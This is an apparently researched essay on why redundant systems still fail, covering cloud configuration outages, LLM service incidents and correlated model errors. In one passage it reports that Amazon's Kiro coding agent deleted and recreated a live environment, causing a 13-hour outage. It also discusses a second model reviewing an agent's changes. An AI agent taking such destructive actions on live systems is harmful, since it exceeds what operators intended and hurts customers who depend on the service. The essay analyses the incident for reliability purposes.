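Systems that make changes safer can also have faults. On 20 February 2026, while this work was still under way, a change at Cloudflare withdrew the Internet routes of some customers who use their own addresses on its network (Tuber and Trumic, 2026, *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*). *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (Hochstein, 2026) points out that staff had been automating a risky manual operation to make changes safer, and the automation contained an undiscovered bug. The same will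 apply to changes made by AI agents.

### Going back to an old version

Automatic rollback needs an old version that still works and a reliable signal that the new one doesn't. Front Door overwrote its good version with the bad settings, and Microsoft now lets staff return to any earlier copy. Keeping several copies takes little storage, but an older configuration may lack a customer's recent changes, such as a security rule added that morning. Old and new software may also be unable to read each other's data.

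Cloudflare lets some teams set low tolerances for errors even though this produces false alarms, each of which stops a good change. A rollback also doesn't repair damage that has already spread. AWS restored the right addresses in less than three hours, but this did not clear the expired leases or the queues.

### Checking what arrives

A simpler defence is for each program to check a new setting before using it. Google's code did not check for blank fields. Cloudflare's code checked the number of features, but the program stopped when the file failed the check.

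A fail-fast component is supposed to stop when it detects a fault, but that helps only if a healthy backup can take over. When every replica receives the same bad file, they all stop together and no backup is left.

Cloudflare therefore changed the rule for its traffic software. If a program cannot read a new configuration, it keeps the old one, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". If it has no old one, it either lets traffic through without the full check or blocks it, depending on which is less harmful for that product. If this rule had been in place in November, the bot filter would have become slightly out of date and hardly anyone would have noticed. But a filter can also run on old data for weeks if nobody watches for rejected updates, and if it lets traffic through when it fails, attackers can get past it by finding a way to break it.

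Microsoft has gone further with a component it calls the Food Taster. Every Front Door server runs an extra process that carries no customer traffic and loads each new configuration first. If that process crashes, the server rejects the configuration and keeps the old one. This uses some capacity on every server. It can detect only faults that appear on loading, so it would miss a configuration that loads properly but fails when a certain kind of request arrives.

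### Isolated cells

None of these checks will catch everything, so providers also try to limit how many customers one fault can reach. They divide a service into cells, each with its own copy of the software and its own group of customers. If a service has 20 equal cells and a bad change reaches only one of them, 95% of customers are unaffected.

Cloudflare has divided Workers, its service for running customers' programs, into cells. New versions go first to a cell that serves only customers on the free plan and reach the most critical cells last. The company used this process more than 50 times in one week. Paying customers are better protected partly because free customers test each release first. Microsoft planned to divide Front Door into very small cells in June 2026, after finding that the usual ways of separating customers, such as giving them their own hardware, were impractical at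 its sites.

Dividing servers into cells requires more spare capacity than keeping them in one large pool. A pool of 100 servers might need only five spares, which can replace any five servers that break. Twenty cells of five servers need at least one spare each, or 20 in all, and a cell that loses two servers is still short of one. Staff also have to monitor and update 20 systems instead of one. AWS kept a single plan for all of DynamoDB's addresses in a region because it "greatly simplifies capacity management".

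The division also has to apply to data and settings. Google's regions were already cells in most respects, with their own servers, databases and copies of Service Control, and Google had released the new code to them one at a time. They still failed together because their databases automatically copied data to one another.

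## Hosted language models as replicated services

A language model writes text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. It uses billions of stored numbers, called weights, to calculate how likely each possible next word is. Its developers set these weights by training the model on large amounts of text. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run their models in data centres and let customers use them over the Internet. One server could not handle every customer's requests, so the companies run many copies of each model.

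Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, describe how Microsoft hosts language models as replicated services. Each copy loads the model's weights onto a group of graphics processors. A load balancer sends each request to a copy with spare capacity and regularly probes the copies to avoid any that have stopped working. Because all the copies of a model have the same weights, any of them can take over from a broken one, but they can also all give the same wrong answer.

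### Outages at the public services

For *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025) collected the reports three companies had posted on their status pages up to the end of August 2024. The table shows five of the eight services they studied. An API lets customers' own programs use a model.

| Service | Days between incidents (mean) | Hours to resolve (mean) | Availability, partial outages counted at 30% | Availability, partial outages counted in full |
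|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 4.0 | 3.6 | 99.66% | 99.36% |
| OpenAI's API | 5.6 | 2.6 | 99.82% | 99.58% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 4.8 | 3.2 | 99.84% | 99.50% |
| Anthropic's API | 5.2 | 2.8 | 99.92% | 99.72% |
| Character.AI | 8.7 | 4.0 | 99.59% | 99.27% |

ChatGPT's 99.66% availability comes to about 30 hours of outage a year, which is close to Gray's figure for a well-managed conventional system of the mid-1980s. ChatGPT had an incident every four days on average, and the average incident lasted 3.6 hours. If every incident had stopped the whole service, ChatGPT would have been available only 96% of the time, so most incidents affected only some users or features, or caused no outage at all. Durations varied widely, with half of ChatGPT's incidents ending within about 80 minutes and 6% of OpenAI's incidents lasting more than a day.

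Status pages commonly count a minute of partial outage as 0.3 minutes of major outage, and the company decides which outages are major. Anthropic classed none of its API's 25 outages as major. The last column, calculated from Chu and colleagues' totals, counts every outage minute in full. It probably overstates the harm, since a partial outage leaves many users unaffected, but it doesn't depend on how the company labels outages. OpenAI also warns that its availability figures combine all models and subscription tiers, so an individual customer's availability may differ.

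The companies published a post-mortem for only 33 of 537 incidents (6%), so these records show how often the services failed but rarely why. The records are two years old, and outages have continued since then. Notebookcheck (2026) lists an incident on 3 September 2026 that caused errors across ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex.

### A second provider as a backup

Using another service from the same company as a backup gives a customer little protection. Anthropic's API had an outage on 83% of the days when Claude had one. OpenAI separated its services better, and its API had an outage on 49% of the days when ChatGPT had one.

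Chu and colleagues found no correlation between outages at different companies and suggest using one company's service as a backup for another's. In their counts, however, ChatGPT had outages on 11% of days overall but on seven of the 29 days (24%) when Claude had one. The numbers are small enough that this could be chance, and both services fail more on weekdays, which would produce some overlap. An outage at one company may also send its users to the other and overload it. Even so, a service from another company is clearly a much better backup than a second service from the same company.

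A rare event could still take down two AI services at once. Notebookcheck warns that subscribing to both helps only if they don't depend on the same infrastructure, and a cloud outage like those of 2025 can stop several AI companies that rent from the same provider. Anthropic and Character.AI both used Google's cloud, yet Claude and Character.AI never had an outage on the same day in the ten months for which both have records. This is weak evidence that the two services fail independently, because independent outages would have coincided only about twice, and ten months can easily pass without a large cloud outage.

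Notebookcheck recommends keeping a smaller model on the user's own hardware for emergencies. This avoids the provider's outages, but the user then has to do the operator's work. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examines 705 failures reported by users of open-source models and traces the main reliability problems to the software environment, configuration and deployment, not to flaws in the models.

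### What Microsoft's engineers had to repair

Providers' internal records contain more detail about causes. Ranganathan and colleagues classified 156 high-severity incidents at Microsoft's service from April to June 2025. The software that runs the models failed in 94 of them (60%). In about 65 of those, requests took too long or the servers ran out of memory or other resources. A spare copy helps little with these problems if it is as busy as the copy that failed.

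Staff ended only seven of the 156 incidents by sending traffic elsewhere and 14 by restarting servers or moving their work. Nearly half ended without intervention. Like the records of incidents at Microsoft Teams, these records leave out failures that failover masked.

Only six of the incidents (4%) are labeled "operational failures", but that label leaves out faulty deployment templates, which are classified under infrastructure, and wrong or missing request headers (the data that tell a server how to handle a request), which are classified under model configuration. Including these raises the total to about 34 incidents, or 22%. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, which covers Microsoft's incidents from 2020 to early 2024, attributes 24.5% of them to configuration and another 12.7% to errors in operation. The people who run AI services seem to cause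 incidents about as often as those who run other cloud services.

Detection was weaker. People, not monitoring software, reported 38% of the incidents at Microsoft's AI services in that earlier period, compared with 14% at its other services. Incidents at the AI services also took about 70% longer to bring under control. Nearly half of these AI services were still in development or on trial, so some of the gap may disappear as monitoring improves. Some may last longer, because in 14.5% of the serious incidents the service was running but returned bad answers.

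### Three bugs that made Claude's answers worse

In August and September 2025, Claude kept answering while three separate bugs degraded some of its output. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives the sequence:

1. On 5 August, Anthropic's system began sending 0.8% of the requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers set up for much longer texts. These servers gave worse answers to ordinary requests.
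2. On 25 August, staff released a wrong setting to servers that used TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally made very unlikely words look likely, so that an English answer might contain a Thai word, or a computer program an obvious error.
3. A day later, staff released new code for choosing the next word. It exposed an old bug that could remove the most likely word from consideration.
4. On 29 August, a routine change to the load balancing sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, two days later, this happened to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

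Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late in the month. It deployed the routing fix on 4 September, 30 days after the bug appeared, and reversed the other two changes between 2 and 12 September. In June, Google's engineers had found the cause of their worldwide crash in ten minutes.

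In December 2024 Anthropic noticed that when its software chose words, the most likely word sometimes disappeared, because parts of the calculation used different numerical precision and could give different answers about which word it was. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which seemed unnecessary by then. But the workaround had also been hiding a second fault, in a fast approximate method for finding the most likely words, which sometimes gave completely wrong results depending on how many requests the chips were processing together.

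This was a Heisenbug in the original sense, because switching on debugging tools could change its behaviour. The same question might get a bad answer once and a good one the next time. A retry would often have worked, but nothing triggered one because the server had reported success.

Retrying was less useful against the routing bug. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages in a conversation usually went to the same server as the first. A Claude user who repeated a misrouted question would probably reach the wrong kind of server again. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

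Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, which limited the damage from the two TPU bugs. Customers who reached Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud encountered neither bug. The variety of chips also slowed diagnosis, because each bug had different symptoms on different platforms and the complaints did not point to one cause.

### Why a crash is easier to mask

When a copy of a model crashes, it stops responding to the load balancer's probes, so the load balancer uses another copy. In the three Claude bugs, the copies responded promptly and reported success. They were not fail-fast, so nothing triggered failover.

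The usual remedy for parts that keep running but give wrong results is to compare several copies and take the majority answer. This is expensive with a language model, and also awkward because the model normally chooses its words partly at random. Two working copies word the same answer differently, so a simple comparison would raise an alarm on almost every request. Comparison works better when the answer is a number, a multiple-choice option, or a program that the system can run against tests. A vote can't correct an error that most of the copies share.

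Providers therefore rely heavily on testing models with sets of questions, but the scores vary by chance. Suppose that a healthy model answers 80% of the test questions correctly, and that every misrouted request gets a wrong answer:

```
fall in the score         0.8% × 80%               = 0.64 points
chance variation in a
  test of 1,000 questions √(0.80 × 0.20 / 1,000)   ≈ 1.3 points
```

The fall is about half the ordinary variation, so nobody would notice it. The test would need about 16,000 questions for the fall to be twice the variation, and more if some misrouted requests still got good answers. A test of any size would miss a routing error if it bypassed the live load balancer.

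Anthropic acknowledges that it relied too much on noisy tests. It also found that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the tests can miss the underlying fault, much as a mirrored pair of discs can hide the failure of one disc. The company has added a check for unexpected characters and promised more sensitive tests that run continuously on the live service. Privacy rules had limited which conversations its engineers could read, and better tests would also reduce the need to read them.

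### When an AI agent is the operator

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands and change files. People cause many outages, but handing their work to agents could eliminate the operator as a cause only if the agents didn't need human decisions. Ranganathan and colleagues found that most incidents at Microsoft's AI service in 2025 still needed them, although tools based on language models helped staff sort incidents and saved them some labour.

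The Standard summarises a Financial Times report from early 2026, based on unnamed people familiar with the matter, that Amazon's cloud unit had at least two outages involving its own AI tools. In mid-December 2025, engineers let a coding agent called Kiro make changes. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a customer-facing system was interrupted for 13 hours.

Amazon published a reply blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of Amazon's 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, because any other tool or a manual action could have caused the same problem. Gizmodo objected that although a person could have made this error, an agent did.

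The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* gives a detail that makes the two accounts easier to reconcile. Two people normally have to approve Kiro's changes, but on this occasion the agent had the permissions of the engineer using it, and these were wider than expected. The outage therefore needed three things:

- Kiro proposed deleting the environment. This was a bad choice for a system that customers were using, although the agent may not have had the information to recognise that.
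- The engineer's permissions allowed the deletion. With narrower permissions, the command would have failed and the system would have stayed up.
- Nobody stopped the change beforehand. A reviewer would probably have questioned a plan to delete a live environment.

Removing any one of these would probably have prevented the outage, so Amazon's explanation, "user error, not AI", leaves out a cause. It is still a reasonable guide to what Amazon should fix first, since narrower permissions protect against careless people and faulty scripts as well as agents. The number of such outages to expect is hard to predict from one incident, because it depends on how often agents make mistakes and how many changes they make. An agent that makes half as many mistakes per change as a person, but ten times as many changes, makes five times as many mistakes in total.

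Gray would presumably have counted this outage under administration whichever side was right. People still choose an agent's task, permissions and reviewers, so the operator category still applies, although people now make some of the mistakes earlier, in those choices, and software makes others. Agents may also make separate teams less independent. Gray expected a remote site to help partly because it had different administrators, but if the administrators at both sites use the same agent, it may suggest the same wrong command to both.

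### A second model as the reviewer

Human approval is slow, so a company might ask another model to check an agent's changes. How much this helps depends on whether the second model misses the same faults that the first one introduces. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, expresses this in a formula. For each task, let b be the chance that the first model introduces a fault, and t the chance that the reviewer misses it:

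```
share of tasks where a fault gets through
  = average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t
```

The covariance is positive when the tasks that are hard for one model are also hard for the other. Suppose that the first model introduces a fault in 5% of tasks and the reviewer misses 10% of faults. If their errors were unrelated, a fault would get through in 0.5% of tasks. Now suppose that a tenth of the tasks are hard for both:

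```
hard tasks   10% × (b = 32%) × (t = 55%)   = 1.76%
easy tasks   90% × (b =  2%) × (t =  5%)   = 0.09%
total                                      = 1.85%
```

The averages are still 5% and 10%, but almost four times as many faults get through. The reviewer remains useful, because without it the fault rate would be 5%.

Choosing a model from another company may not remove the covariance, because companies train their models on much of the same public text. Ghanem recommends measuring the covariance directly, by comparing how often a reviewer misses the first model's faults with how often it misses faults from other sources. He also points to tests, code analysers and mathematical proofs, which don't share a language model's blind spots for the kinds of fault they cover. In the Amazon case, a fixed rule against deleting live environments would have worked no matter how similar the agent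 and its reviewer were.

### How often models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions, using published results from Helm, a Stanford testing project, and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. To avoid counting agreement on correct answers, they looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option.

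| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Agreement if wrong answers were random | 33% | 13% |
| Agreement measured | 60% | 42% |

The Helm questions have three wrong options each, which gives the 33%. Most of the Hugging Face questions have nine. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. If that continues, better models will be less independent as backups for each other, although each will make fewer errors.

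Random guessing is a low baseline because some wrong options are tempting, and people would also tend to choose the same ones. Mistakes in the answer key also inflate agreement. If 3% of the official answers are wrong, two good models will often both answer those questions correctly and be marked wrong. Such cases make up a larger share of an accurate model's errors, so they could explain part of the link between accuracy and agreement, though probably not all of it.

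*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem more directly, using rough numerical estimates from 15 small models. The models tended to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 after adjusting for extreme values. An audit found possible mistakes in 5.5% of the official answers, but removing those questions made little difference.

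In the same study, repeated answers from a single model varied independently around that model's average, so averaging many of them removes the random variation but not the model's consistent error, just as a retry gets past a Heisenbug but not a Bohrbug. Averaging across different models did little better. If the models' errors had been independent, averaging should have reduced the consistent error by a factor of up to 3.9, but the actual reductions ranged from none to a factor of 1.65.

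Voting among models has had mixed results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. If the errors had been independent, 15 models each right only 75% of the time would have reached about 98% by voting.

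In *Hidden Clones* (2026), a vote among 17 models answering questions about pictures scored 86.7%, barely above the best model's 86.3%. The vote got every question wrong in a subset making up 2.5% of the total, while the best model alone got 79% of that subset right. Five of the models belonged to one family and often made the same errors, so they had too much influence on the result.

Voting did better in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), which repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents instead of students. The agents' 48 programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Using different agents and programming languages did not make the failures independent. Majority voting still significantly reduced the average number of failures. Many of the shared faults came from a few weaknesses in the specification,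 so a clearer specification might prevent more of them than additional programs would.

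## What the studies share, and where hardware and power still matter

Nearly every study so far has ranked hardware below software, people or changes to the system as a cause of outages, but two large data sets differ. *A large-scale study of failures in high-performance computing systems* (Schroeder and Gibson, 2006) found that hardware was the largest cause of failures in the supercomputers at Los Alamos, an American national laboratory. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, surveys their operators every year. In the *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), more than half of the operators who described a recent serious outage blamed power.

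| System | Years | Sample | Source of reports | Rule for assigning a cause | Leading causes | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tandem | seven months, paper of 1985 | 107 outages | customers | one each; maintenance if work was under way | administration 42%, software 25% | 18% |
| Tandem | 1985–1990 | about 800 outages | customers | one each | software 62%, operations 15% | about 10% in 1989 |
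| US telephone network | 1992–1994 | 303 outages | companies, to their regulator | one each; "software" means errors in code only | company staff 25%, other people 24% | 19% |
| Three Internet services | early 2000s | 117 service failures | the services' staff | first part to fail | operators at two services, network at one | 10–30% |
| 32 cloud services | 2009–2015 | 242 outages with a known cause | news and company statements | every label the report supported | upgrades 22%, network 21%, bugs 21% | up to 12% |
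| Google's networks | two years, paper of 2016 | 103 failures | Google's staff | one of three groups | none dominant | one of the three groups |
| Microsoft Teams | paper of 2022 | 152 incidents | Microsoft's staff | one each | code bugs 27%, other services 16%, infrastructure 16% | no separate figure |
| Los Alamos supercomputers | 1996–2005 | about 23,000 failures | monitoring software and administrators | administrator's diagnosis | hardware, then software (5–24%) | 30% to over 60% |
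| Data centres (Uptime) | survey of 2026 | 85 outages | operators, anonymously | operator's choice of one primary cause | power 56% | no separate figure |

(Two entries come from Schroeder and Gibson's summary of earlier work: the 800 outages in the Tandem census, and the 10–30% for the Internet services, which is a range for four studies together.)

### Which figures can be compared

Very few of these percentages are safe to compare, because they depend so much on what each study asked. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports that the Uptime Institute gets a different leading cause from each of its three methods. Data centre operators most often blame power for their latest serious outage. When the institute asked for the most common cause of any outage in an IT service, network problems came first with 23% and power second with 21%. Among the 122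 outages it collected from news and other public sources in 2025, damage to fibre and cables was the most common cause. A cut cable that disconnects a whole region is more likely to make the news than a failed battery in one company's data centre.

Categories also vary between sources, and human error varies most. In the slides *Cloud Outages, Fast and Slow*, Gupta (2025) names human error as the leading cause of data centre outages, giving 85% on one slide and 70% on another, and credits the 85% to the Uptime Institute. But the institute generally doesn't treat human error as a root cause. It asks separately how much human error contributed. In 2026, 92% of operators said it had contributed at least a little, and fewer than a third called it a major contributor. Power can therefore be the primary cause of 56% of outages even though 92% of operators report some contribution from human error.

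One outage can fit several categories even when everyone agrees on the facts. In late 2025, a procedural mistake during cooling system maintenance stopped a chiller at a CyrusOne data centre, and trading systems at CME, a large futures exchange, were down for 11 hours. The Uptime Institute lists the cause as a cooling failure. Gray would have counted it under maintenance, and Oppenheimer and colleagues probably under operator error.

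The share of failures recorded as "unknown" also depends on how well administrators know the machines. When Los Alamos installed its first large clusters of a new design, administrators could not find the cause of more than 90% of the failures. Within two years the figure was below 10%, because they had learned how the machines behaved. Hardware's recorded share could have risen in that time even if hardware was failing no more often.

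The share of outages due to one cause is also a poor guide to how often that cause strikes. Power's share in the Uptime survey rose from 45% in 2025 to 56% in 2026, which looks like a marked deterioration. Multiplying it by the share of operators who had a significant outage gives a calmer picture:

```

2025     2026
operators with any outage in three years       50%      47%
× share of these that were significant
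  or worse                                     28%      27%
× share of those due to power                  45%      56%

= operators with a significant power outage   6.3%     7.1%
```

The share rose by about a quarter, from 45% to 56%, but the rate rose by only an eighth. With 96 answers in one year and 85 in the next, a difference in the share at least this large would arise by chance about one time in seven. Donnellan and colleagues think that 2025 was unusually low and that 2026 may be a return to normal.

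Most of the people who supplied the reports, including Tandem's customers and the cloud providers, had some reason to leave things out. The Los Alamos records are probably the most complete, because a monitoring system alerted staff whenever a machine went down, and people from different departments handled each record. The Uptime Institute rates the accuracy of public reports as "poor" and that of its own surveys as "fair/good".

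Comparisons that mix such sources can be badly wrong. Connect2NonStop's *System Outages* (2025) compares Gray's 1985 percentages with figures for 2025, in which software causes 50% of outages, people 30%, networks 18%, other companies' services 12% and cyberattacks 10%. These add up to 120% even without hardware, which is listed as "<5%", and the article doesn't describe any sample behind them. It also renames Gray's "administration" category as human error, although more than half of that category was maintenance, and Gray often attributed outages to maintenance only because it was under way when they occurred.

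Two causes in the same study can be compared if people reported both equally well, and one source can show a trend if it counts the same way each year and gives rates. A finding is stronger when the known bias works against it. Under-reporting of other causes at Tandem made hardware's share look too high, so the low hardware share in fault-tolerant systems is much better established than the ranking of the larger causes.

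### Cook's objection to root causes

Richard Cook, a physician at the University of Chicago who worked on patient safety, objected to naming a single cause at all. Cook, in *How Complex Systems Fail*, sets out the argument in 18 short points, which he first circulated in the late 1990s. Psych Safety notes that no journal ever formally published them, although they became one of the most quoted texts on safety. The core of the argument is this:

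1. Hazardous systems have many layers of defence, such as backups, training and procedures, and these stop most faults.
2. An accident therefore needs several small faults at once. Each is necessary, and only together are they sufficient.
3. Small faults are always present. Removing all of them would cost too much, and before an accident it is hard to see how they might combine.
4. Picking out one of them as the "root cause" has no technical basis. People do it because they want something specific to blame.

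Cook adds that anyone who knows how an accident ended will overestimate how obvious the warning signs were. *each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (2012) applies the argument to web operations, and *Not causal chains, but interactions and adaptations* (2025) repeats it in criticizing an official British guide to investigating accidents.

The cloud outages fit this description well. Google lost traffic during routine electrical work only because a router was slow, a monitoring script had a bug and the backup network was too small. The deletion by Amazon's coding agent happened only because a bad proposal was combined with wide permissions and no reviewer.

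If Cook is right, a table that lists one cause per outage partly reflects the analyst's choice. Suppose each of 100 outages needed both a bug and a configuration change that exposed it. One analyst could attribute all 100 to bugs and another could attribute all 100 to configuration changes, without either making a factual mistake.

Three kinds of evidence remain valid despite the objection. First, an analyst can record facts about an outage without choosing a cause, as Govindan and colleagues did when they found that nearly 70 of Google's 103 network failures happened during planned work. Second, rates from a consistent source show whether outages became rarer after a design change. Third, an analyst can count how many outages a given remedy would have prevented, such as the 26 of 40 at Online where testing the live system would have helped. Cook's premise supports such counts, since removing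 any one necessary condition prevents the accident. Because the counts overlap, they can add up to far more than 100%, which makes them awkward to tabulate but not wrong.

Cook claims that an identical accident is extraordinarily unlikely because the mixture of hidden faults keeps changing. That may be true in a hospital, but it is less convincing for software, because companies sell thousands of copies with the same faults. Finding and fixing a specific software fault is well worth the effort: preventing repeat failures from known faults would have tripled the time between system failures at Tandem, according to Lee and Iyer's model.

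He is more convincing when he warns that eliminating frequent small failures with new technology can create rare large ones. These are hard to trace to the new technology because many other changes may follow before the first accident. AT&T's 1990 crash came from an update meant to make the network more robust. Redundancy may have the same effect. If it replaces many small hardware outages with an occasional failure of the whole system, a study of a year or two will probably record the drop in small outages but miss the larger failure.

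### Supercomputers at Los Alamos

Schroeder and Gibson had records from 22 supercomputers with a total of 4,750 machines, or nodes. The supercomputers mostly ran long simulations, for instance of ageing nuclear weapons, which often took months on many nodes at once. Every few hours a simulation saved a checkpoint. When a node failed, the job stopped and restarted on other nodes from the last checkpoint, or from the beginning if there was none.

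This arrangement limits how much work a failure destroys, but no backup keeps the job running. The records also count every node failure that needed an administrator, whether or not users noticed. These failures are closer to the component failures at Online and Content, where hardware and software problems also outnumbered operator errors, than to the outages Tandem's customers reported.

The system with the most failures had 1,024 nodes and 1,159 failures a year. An average node failed about once in eleven months, but some node failed every seven and a half hours, so a simulation that used the whole machine would have stopped about three times a day.

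So hardware does not seem to have led at Los Alamos because it was unusually bad. By Gray's estimate, a Tandem system had a hardware fault every nine or ten days, far more often than a single node failed at Los Alamos. (The comparison is rough, since a Tandem system had several processors and about ten discs, and some of the faults were minor.) The main difference was masking. For a system with figures inside the range at Los Alamos, masking nine out of ten hardware failures would change the breakdown like this:

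```
                          as recorded    nine in ten hardware

failures masked
hardware                      60                6
software                      20               20
all other and unknown         20               20

hardware's share              60%              13%
```

The result is lower than the 18% that Gray measured at Tandem. The two studies therefore agree better than their headline figures suggest.

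Hardware isn't always the main cause of outages in systems without redundancy, though. *Failure Data Analysis of HPC Systems* (2013) reports that software caused two thirds of the outages of Seaborg, a supercomputer at another American research centre. These may have been outages of the whole machine. A broken processor usually stops one node, while a fault in a shared file system or scheduler can stop them all.

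Human error was rarely recorded as a cause of failure at Los Alamos. Schroeder and Gibson suggest that it may have caused some of the failures with no known cause, which made up 20–30% of failures in most systems. They also point out that a laboratory with national security duties can spend more on its infrastructure than a company would.

Hardware failures were not always independent either. One type of processor had a design flaw, and processor problems accounted for more than half of the failures in the systems that used it. In the early years of another cluster, over 30% of the intervals between failures were zero, meaning that two or more nodes failed at once. Schroeder and Gibson did not analyse why, but the usual calculation, which assumes independent failures, would have greatly overstated the reliability of a backup on another node of that cluster.

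At Los Alamos, failures were nearly twice as frequent on weekdays as at weekends, although hardware was the largest cause. Schroeder and Gibson think this is because the machines had more, and more varied, work to do on weekdays. Heavy use may therefore also explain more of the weekday rise in cloud service failures than the new software releases that Talluri and colleagues suspect.

### Power in the data centre

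Uptime's 2026 survey ran online in April and May and received responses from more than 800 data centre owners and operators. Only 85 answered the question about the primary cause of their latest serious outage, so the share who named power, 56%, is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. But power has been the most commonly named cause in every survey since 2020, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

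Operators usually install spare power equipment. In 44% of the data centres, the most common arrangement was a complete second set of power equipment, and another 40% had one more unit than they needed. When the public grid fails, batteries in an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) carry the load while generators start, and a transfer switch then connects the generators.

This backup equipment causes many of the power-related outages. In its other survey of 2026, the institute asked 129 operators for the most common causes of such outages, allowing up to three answers each. UPS failures were named by 39%, transfer switches by 34% and generators by 28%. The institute does not count a grid failure as a cause, because a data centre should be able to survive one. Its figure for power therefore mostly covers cases in which the masking failed, as the Tandem table did for discs.

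A UPS or a transfer switch can also be a shared component. If one supplies a room of 500 servers, its failure stops all 500, however many copies of a program they run. Two separate supplies help only if each server connects to both. The share of operators who reported outages from equipment with a single power cord rose significantly in 2026.

Environmental failures, meaning power cuts and air conditioning failures, can also be slow to repair. At Los Alamos, half of them took more than four and a half hours to resolve, compared with a median of about one hour for hardware failures.

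Power nevertheless contributed to only 9% of the cloud outages with a known cause in the study by Gunawi and colleagues. Most of the gap is probably because the Uptime survey counts outages at data centres, while the cloud study counts outages of services. If a data centre loses power, its operator has an outage, but a cloud service that runs in three data centres may carry on, and the news then doesn't report it. The Uptime survey is therefore a good guide to what stops a single data centre, but the cloud studies are a better guide for a service spread over several.

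Good operation matters as well as equipment. In the 2026 survey, 89% of the operators who had an impactful outage thought that better management, processes or configuration would have prevented it.

### The loss of a whole site

In September 2025 a lithium-ion battery overheated and caught fire while workers were removing it from a South Korean government data centre. According to Donnellan and colleagues, the fire injured staff, disrupted hundreds of systems, including emergency services, and permanently destroyed hundreds of terabytes of government data. The lost data evidently had no usable copy elsewhere.

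Spare servers and mirrored discs offer very little protection against a fire in their building. The batteries that data centres normally use for backup during power failures can also create a fire hazard. The Uptime Institute finds that major data centre fires have gradually become more frequent and names lithium-ion UPS batteries as a clear contributing factor, although the construction of many new data centres may explain part of the increase.

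Gray's sample included one fire and one flood in about 1,300 system-years, or one site disaster per 650 years of operation. His field data imply that a mirrored pair of discs suffered a double failure once in 300 to 800 years, so for any one pair, a site disaster was about as likely as a double failure. Two disasters are too few for a reliable rate, but they support his advice to keep a third copy at another site.

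A remote site protects only what operators have copied to it. If it has spare servers but month-old data, operators can restore the service but will lose a month of records. Telecommunications buildings can be harder to replace than data because the cables meet there. A fire at Cairo's Ramses telephone exchange in 2025 killed people and disrupted connections across Egypt, including emergency and financial services.

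### Processors that compute wrong results

A defective processor may return a wrong number and keep running, which makes the fault harder to detect than a dead disc or a fire. The best-known example is Intel's Pentium. In 1994 a mathematician discovered that early copies gave slightly wrong results when dividing certain pairs of numbers.

A processor that produces a wrong result and keeps running isn't fail-fast. It continues to send its "I am alive" messages, so no backup takes over. It may write the wrong result to a mirrored pair of discs, which then holds two matching copies of the error.

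Checksums, the usual protection for data, do not help either. A checksum is a short number calculated from a piece of data and used to detect changes in storage or in transit. If the processor produced the wrong data before calculating the checksum, the data and checksum will still match. Gray also wanted programs to check their own inputs, intermediate results and outputs. These checks catch impossible results, such as a negative age, but not wrong results that are plausible.

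Running a calculation on two processors and comparing the results reveals a defect in one of them, but takes twice the computing. If the flaw is in the design, as it was in the Pentium, identical processors will give the same wrong answer. Checking only a sample of the work takes less computing but finds defects more slowly. If the operator repeats 1% of the work on another processor, a defective processor will make about 100 errors, on average, before a check catches one.

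None of the studies in the table can show how often hardware makes silent errors. At Los Alamos, a record began when the monitoring system detected that a node was down, so a node that miscalculated but stayed up was not recorded. Tandem's customers reported systems that had stopped. The hardware share in each study therefore counts only visible failures, and a low share is not evidence that silent errors are rare.

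### Which faults redundancy removes

The evidence indicates that redundancy prevents outages from faults that strike replicas separately and that the system detects. Other faults can still cause outages, whether they begin in hardware, software or a person's mistake.

| Fault | Strikes replicas separately? | Detected? | What redundancy does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead disc or processor | usually | yes | masks nearly all |
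| Software fault that halts a Tandem processor | mostly | yes | masks about three quarters |
| Bad setting sent to every server | no | often, but late | little |
| Failed UPS that supplies a whole room | no | yes | little within the room |
| Fire | no | yes | little without a second site |
| Processor that miscalculates | usually | no | little |

The VAXcluster studied by Tang and colleagues fits this well. They scored how much useful service the cluster delivered during each kind of error, with 1 meaning full service. The score was 0.74 during disc errors but only 0.05 during software errors. The cluster had redundancy against both, but the redundancy evidently helped far more with disc errors.

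Overload and broken spares fit the finding too. Excess demand reaches all the replicas at once, so moving work between them does not help. A backup generator that will not start has an undetected fault, so operators have to test backups regularly.

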